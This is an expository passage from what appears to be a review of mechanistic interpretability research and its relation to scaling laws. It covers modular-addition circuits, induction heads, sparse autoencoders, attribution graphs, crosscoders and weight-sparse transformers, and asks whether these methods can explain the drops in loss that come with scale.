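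These measures can only be calculated once we know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the sudden change will come. Grokking also needs unusual conditions. When the group used enough training data, the training and test losses fell together. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the setup somewhat non-standard. Language models mostly train on each text once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it first and generalise thousands of passes later. The example still shows that a circuit can grow steadily while the test score stays flat.

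### Do all networks add the same way?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found evidence of a second algorithm in small transformers they trained to add modulo 59. They called the method described by Nanda's group the Clock. When they made the attention weights the same for every input, the network seemed to use another method, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives the right answer, 6. The point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. For 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre itself, so it has no direction and the method fails. The score for an answer c is therefore the Clock score multiplied by a factor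 that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The network makes up for the failures by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Both kinds of network learned the task, so their answers could not distinguish the two algorithms, but their output scores could. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong's group also measured how much the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

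Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded the original networks and examined the values entering the feed-forward neurons. In a group of neurons that shared a frequency, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, where the values formed a disc of halfway points. This was true of the supposed Clock network too, and they concluded that the Clock form is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Both sets of measurements could be correct, because Zhong's group mostly compared outputs, while this group examined an earlier stage of the computation. But a shared representation at that stage does not by itself explain why the outputs depend so differently on distance.

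In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more general description that covers both, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network that does modular addition, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share. The groups are only approximate when the modulus is prime, like 113. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, which the researchers confirmed in networks of several designs.

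Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. A general description is more likely to hold for other networks, but it leaves out facts about each one. This matters for large language models because researchers can't study every model and would like to use a circuit found in one to learn about others.

### Why training chooses these frequencies

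He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* how frequencies emerge from random weights. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of frequencies and ended with only one. During training, the frequency that starts strongest in a neuron, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron learns, much as they determine which attention head grows first in the models of Zhang, Saxe and Latham.

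A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but neurons that share a frequency have waves with evenly spread shifts, so their errors largely cancel when the network adds their outputs. The proofs mostly assume neurons that square their input, although the experiments used the more common ReLU.

He's group describes grokking as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay first removes noise and then refines the frequencies. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats training as a contest between memorising and generalising circuits, and suggests that no other circuits affect the loss in modular addition. For this one task, researchers can now explain much of what the network learned, how it stores and computes the solution, and why training favoured that solution over memorisation. But a network that adds perfectly has nothing left to learn,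 so the task offers little insight into why larger language models keep improving.

### A circuit that continues repeated text

Induction heads are attention heads that help language models continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the model now reads "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". The circuit needs two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then contains a record that the previous token was "Mrs".
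2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head searches for positions with a matching record, finds "Dursley", and raises its score in the output.

The circuit works on random sequences of tokens, so it can't be a store of memorised phrases. It can also make predictions worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. As induction heads formed, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

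The group studied 34 transformers and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model benefits from more context. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer transformers, which have no earlier layer to supply the first step.

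To test whether the connection was causal, Olsson's group changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which performs the first step of the circuit without an extra layer. If induction heads cause the improvement, even a one-layer model with this change should show it. It did, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. The group also obtained stronger evidence by removing individual heads, but only in small models. The table gives the group's own assessment of the evidence.

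| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The group also described how the evidence might be misleading. Models may learn to combine heads from different layers at around this time, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. For large models, the group had only 15 saved copies from all of training, so the events may not have coincided as closely as they seemed. The benefit from context stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but other mechanisms could have taken over without changing the total.

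### Other heads and later evidence

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and function-vector heads seem to matter more for that than induction heads. A function-vector head produces a vector that represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

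Researchers found function-vector heads by patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one attention head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

In an initial test, removing induction heads also reduced the models' accuracy. But heads with high induction scores tended to have high function-vector scores too, so removing the top induction heads also removed some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy when they kept the strongest induction heads.

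This doesn't refute Olsson's result on the measure Olsson used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit from longer text more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The two studies seemed to disagree mainly because they used the same term for two different abilities.

Many function-vector heads also started out as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the other direction. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes another change of role, in a small transformer trained to choose between labels in its context. Cutting the direct connection between its first-layer heads and the output lowered its final accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, though, those heads had helped reduce the loss, which an ablation of the finished network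 would not have shown.

For the timing, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple formula. If each batch has B sequences of C tokens, induction heads start to form after about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates of the weights. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch therefore needs fewer updates but about nine times as many tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, though this seems to come largely from the runs used for the fit, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

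The formula predicts when a circuit will form but doesn't describe how the circuit works. It applies only when pairs of tokens recur within a sequence often and reliably enough, and no induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

### Learning mechanics and interpretability

Simon and colleagues want many more laws of this kind. By "learning mechanics" they mean a future theory that would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, the sharpness or the best learning rate, from the basic equations of training. Their group includes Atanasov, Bordelon, Cohen and Michaud, who worked on the theories of ridge regression, feature learning, the edge of stability and quanta.

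They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Interpretability is still mostly qualitative and relies on human judgement. They consider this natural because meaningful concepts are hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels. Learning mechanics would be precise, but too far removed from meaning to reveal what a feature represents.

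The group expects the two approaches to support each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in a network's activations, that each circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network, and that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold, and interpretability gives the theory specific things to explain. This has already happened with modular addition, where Nanda's group found the frequencies and He's group later derived how gradient descent selects them.

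Learning mechanics is still mostly a plan. Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings. They also write that measured exponents do not look like simple fractions, which conflicts with Liu and Gore's argument for an exponent of one third.

### Does a law for the loss need circuits?

Predicting the loss doesn't require knowing the circuits. Similarly, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing the motion of individual molecules. Hoffmann's group fitted the Chinchilla formula without looking inside any network. Several theories of the exponent don't involve circuits either. The spectral theories, for example, make no assumption about which algorithm a model uses to represent the patterns it has learned. Two networks that do addition have the same loss if they are equally confident in the right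 answers, even if one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses the Pizza algorithm.

Induction heads are the best-understood circuit in language models, but they can't be the main reason that larger models have lower loss. They form after about the same amount of training in small and large models, and in Olsson's experiments the benefit from a longer context was about the same across many model sizes. Function-vector heads are a better candidate because they matter more in larger models, but Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks, not how much these heads contribute to the difference in loss between sizes.

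There is more reason to look inside a network when several theories predict the same loss curve. For instance, the loss curves of the Pythia models were compatible with a bottleneck in either the output softmax or attention. Liu's group had a reason to prefer attention only after taking measurements inside the models.

Circuits can also affect how well an architecture performs. One-layer transformers can't normally form induction heads, and in Olsson's small models, the loss curves of deeper networks first separated from the one-layer curve when those heads appeared. A scaling law fitted to one-layer models would therefore not apply to deeper ones, and the losses alone would not explain why.

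Of the theories, the quanta theory most needs evidence about circuits, because it predicts that a model ten times as large has about ten times as many separate skills. To check this directly, researchers would have to find the skills in models of several sizes, measure how much each one lowers the loss, and add up the results. Nanda's group needed a lot of manual work to explain a single skill in a one-layer network, so nobody could do this by hand for a language model.

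## What interpretability has found in large language models, and what it leaves out

Large models contain too many circuits for people to find by hand, so researchers train additional networks to pick out features automatically. They have used these tools to find millions of features in commercial models and to trace how the models reach some of their answers. The tools leave part of each model unexplained. In the one case where researchers have expressed this part in terms of training computation, it contributed as much to the model's performance as a tenfold increase in computation would.

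### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate the overlapping features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

Researchers first record the activation vector x at one layer while the model reads ordinary text. The encoder calculates a strength for each of n features, where n is much larger than the number of entries in x:

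fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature. It tries to rebuild x by adding up these directions in proportion to the strengths:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Gradient descent adjusts e, b, c and d to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

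In the earlier example, three features have directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. The directions add up to zero, so an activation equal to d₁ can also be written as 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths. If only one feature is active and its true strength is 1, the total of the error and the penalty is lowest when the autoencoder sets the strength to 1 − λ/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest strengths for each token.

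Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. Those passages show only a correlation, so researchers then test the label by changing the feature's strength while the model runs. Templeton's group found a feature that responded to bugs in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. When the group set it to a high value on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

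### What larger dictionaries find

The set of decoder directions is called a dictionary. Researchers choose its size in advance, but some features end up unused. Templeton's group called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the autoencoder | Dead | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

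Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the group found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. A dictionary with n features in use had about an even chance of including a concept that made up one in n words of text. To have that chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion words, a dictionary would need roughly a billion features.

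This pattern resembles the quanta theory, in which a model learns the most common skills first. But it describes the order in which the autoencoder learns. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text very similar to Claude's training data, so they couldn't tell whether the autoencoder or Claude was responsible for the pattern. A missing feature also doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept, since features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

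Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. They trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a power law with a floor to the share of the variation in the activations that remained unexplained. With 32 active features per token, their formula is approximately

error = 1.5/n^0.16 + 0.20

| Features, n | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
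| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A dictionary 128 times as large therefore reduces the unexplained share from 42% to 30%. Allowing 128 active features per token lowers the floor only to 0.18. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, from 0.12 to 0.18, for models that turn whole texts into vectors, though its formula has no floor.

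The group also compared language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. One possible reason is that larger models represent more features. Another is that they usually have longer activation vectors, which may be harder to rebuild from 32 features whatever the vectors represent. The result therefore can't be used to count what a larger model has learned.

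### The error that remains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used autoencoders that others had trained to study the unexplained part of activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector, and they called the rest nonlinear error. A feature that the dictionary hasn't learned yet could leave linearly predictable error, because a linear function can estimate the feature's strength from the activation.

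In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, making the dictionary many times larger shrank only the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. When the group trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear error gave a less accurate reconstruction and features that were harder to interpret. Both parts affected the language model's loss in proportion to their size. Using autoencoders from earlier layers to predict the nonlinear error reduced it somewhat, and a better encoder reduced it only slightly.

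Gao's group measured how much what the reconstruction misses matters for prediction by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. In the two Chinchilla fits, cutting training computation to a tenth raises the reducible loss by 40% to 50%.

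The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor autoencoder gets a high score. The comparison with training computation is more useful for questions about scaling. By that comparison, the substitution cancels the benefit of the last tenfold increase in computation. A dictionary with an error this large can't be a complete account of what GPT-4 learned, though the missing information may not be what it learned from that last increase.

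### Tracing one answer

An autoencoder finds features at one layer but does not show how they combine to produce an answer. Researchers study that with a transcoder, which learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input using sparse features. These features can then replace the network's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used it to build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

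1. They replace the feed-forward networks with transcoder features and leave the attention layers in place.
2. They add whatever is needed at each layer to match the original model exactly on this prompt. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
3. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. The effect of one feature on the next is then linear, so they can calculate each contribution as the earlier feature's strength times the weight of the connection.
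4. They remove the features that matter least to the answer. This usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

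The graph contained both kinds of path. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. The other ran more directly from Dallas to Austin. The group then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features mostly unchanged, but the model's answers were no longer capitals. When the group replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

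This is direct evidence for part of the argument that predicting text can require computation. Claude used an intermediate fact that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and changing that fact changed the answer in the expected way. The example doesn't show when the model learned to do this, or whether a smaller model would lack the Texas step or have a weaker version of it.

The group also found signs of planning in poetry. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude wrote the second. Suppressing them there changed the last word of the second line. The group found such features in about half the poems it examined.

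### How often the graphs work

Lindsey's group estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The most serious gap is that the graphs include the information an attention head moves but not why it attends to one position rather than another. When an induction head completes a repeated name, for example, the graph shows which earlier word the prediction came from but not the matching step that found it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

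Error nodes can also hide all of the computation that researchers want to trace. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

A graph may also describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses. To check this, Ameisen's group compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes in the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. Larger dictionaries reproduced the model's outputs better, but they didn't reproduce the effects of these changes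 more accurately and may have been slightly worse at it.

Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the model's most likely token in half of the cases. The test used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on all text would probably be higher. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, later replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

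### Words the model could say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another way to read activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of training a dictionary, they measured how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the final layer. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand prompts, and over the current position and all later ones, to get a matrix J for each layer. The readout is then

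softmax(W norm(Jh))

where h is the activation and W is the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into scores for tokens. The result is a ranking of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Other readouts showed that the model had detected a bug in code before mentioning it. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning.

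Gurnee's group compares this set of representations with the global workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. The comparison is about function, and the group takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey. The Anthropic group revised its report partly in response to their questions.

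The method identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens unless researchers extend it, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. The group also compared a model before and after post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. After post-training, the readouts included the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. This shows what post-training adds, but a comparison between models of different sizes would be more relevant to scaling.

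### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A crosscoder makes such comparisons easier. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of two or more networks on the same text and represents them with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each network. If the vector is long for one network and close to zero for the other, only the first network seems to use the feature.

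*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to copies of a Pythia model saved after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Many early features detected particular tokens, while later ones responded to groups of them, such as nouns derived from verbs. This change continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. The model's answers came to depend less on low-level features and those the researchers couldn't interpret, and more on features for grammar.

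This is some of the most direct evidence of what a model gains as its loss falls. It suggests that training reorganises features as well as adding new ones, which is a problem for theories that only count separate skills. But training for longer is at best a rough substitute for using a larger network. Du's models had similar scores at equal loss whatever their size, but they didn't necessarily have the same features.

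The crosscoders also reconstructed the model's activations imperfectly. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the saved copies were further apart in training. A feature that appears in only one copy may therefore exist in both, with the crosscoder having failed to find it in the other.

### Building networks that are easier to read

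Researchers can also train a network so that its own connections are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

They then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks. For each task, they replaced as many neurons and other internal values as possible with their averages while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed target. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A neuron in an early layer detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double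 marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. From this, the group predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, an error nobody had looked for. Given long lists, the model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

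Making a network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its loss and its interpretability. But these models are extremely inefficient to train and run. The group hasn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and it doubts that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. It fully interpreted only three circuits, each of which took about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

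Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks. It divides their weights into parts instead of their activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that was cheaper than its predecessor but tested it only on small models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

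W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each term responds to one direction in its input, vᵢ, and writes to one direction in its output, uᵢ. The terms are trained so that only a few are needed for any given input, and any combination of the others can be removed without changing the model's output. This is a stricter test than removing all the others together, because two terms could have large effects that cancel out, and removing only one of them would then change the output. Training therefore includes a search for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

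The group found attention computations spread over several heads, which attribution graphs can't explain. It also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions. The terms and a remainder that the method tracks separately add up to the model's actual weights, so researchers don't need a replacement network. Researchers don't know whether this works for a model thousands of times larger.

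### Three objections

One objection is that the features depend on the dictionary's size. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest of the three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Defenders can reply that maps also show more detail at larger scales, and that changing a feature's strength has predictable effects however finely researchers divide the concept. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what influences an answer, but it doesn't help anyone count a model's skills, because the total depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Bushnaq and colleagues report less of this feature splitting with parameter decomposition.

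Simple methods can also do better than autoencoders. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did worse on these unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. However, a probe needs labelled examples of something researchers already know they want to find, whereas an autoencoder can turn up features nobody thought to look for. Researchers need that kind of discovery to explain what scale adds, because they don't have a list of what larger models have learned.

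The third objection is that the explanations may not match what the model does. Experiments on the original model can confirm individual steps, as they did for Dallas and Texas, but that doesn't establish that the rest of the graph is right. In Ameisen's results, small discrepancies grow from layer to layer, which is a specific reason to doubt it.

### Full explanations or useful ones

These problems have left researchers disagreeing about the field's aims. Some still want to reverse engineer whole networks. Lee Sharkey, who worked on both parameter decomposition papers, led a 2025 review of open problems, and a central one was finding a better way to divide networks into parts. Gao and Rajaram's group also wants to understand circuits completely, down to individual connections.

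Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved away from this aim. In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind said it had turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of current models, measuring progress on concrete tasks, and using the simplest method that works. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further that May in an essay called "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". They argued that years of work had produced few useful results and that systems as complex as language models may not have explanations short enough for a person to follow.

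The case for narrower aims is strong in practical work, since someone who wants to detect a harmful request can leave most of the model unexplained. But an explanation of scaling has to cover most of the reducible loss, which is spread over a huge number of small regularities. Researchers with practical aims don't attempt this, and those with more ambitious aims have so far come closest in models with tens of millions of parameters or nonzero weights.

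### Explaining a drop in loss

A crosscoder could suggest which features a larger model has that a smaller one lacks, because the two networks' activation vectors don't have to be the same length. Researchers could then remove these features from the larger model and compare the resulting increases in loss with the measured difference in loss between the two models.

The errors of current tools are too large for this. By the published Chinchilla formula, a model with 1.6 billion parameters should have a loss 0.36 nats lower than one with 160 million parameters trained on the same text. An error of 0.2 nats, near the upper end of what was typical for the Pythia crosscoders, would be more than half of that gap. The increases in loss from removing individual parts of a network might not add up to the gap either, since other parts can compensate for a missing one.

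As of October 2026, no published study appears to have explained a measured drop in loss between two sizes of language model by naming the mechanisms responsible and adding up their contributions.
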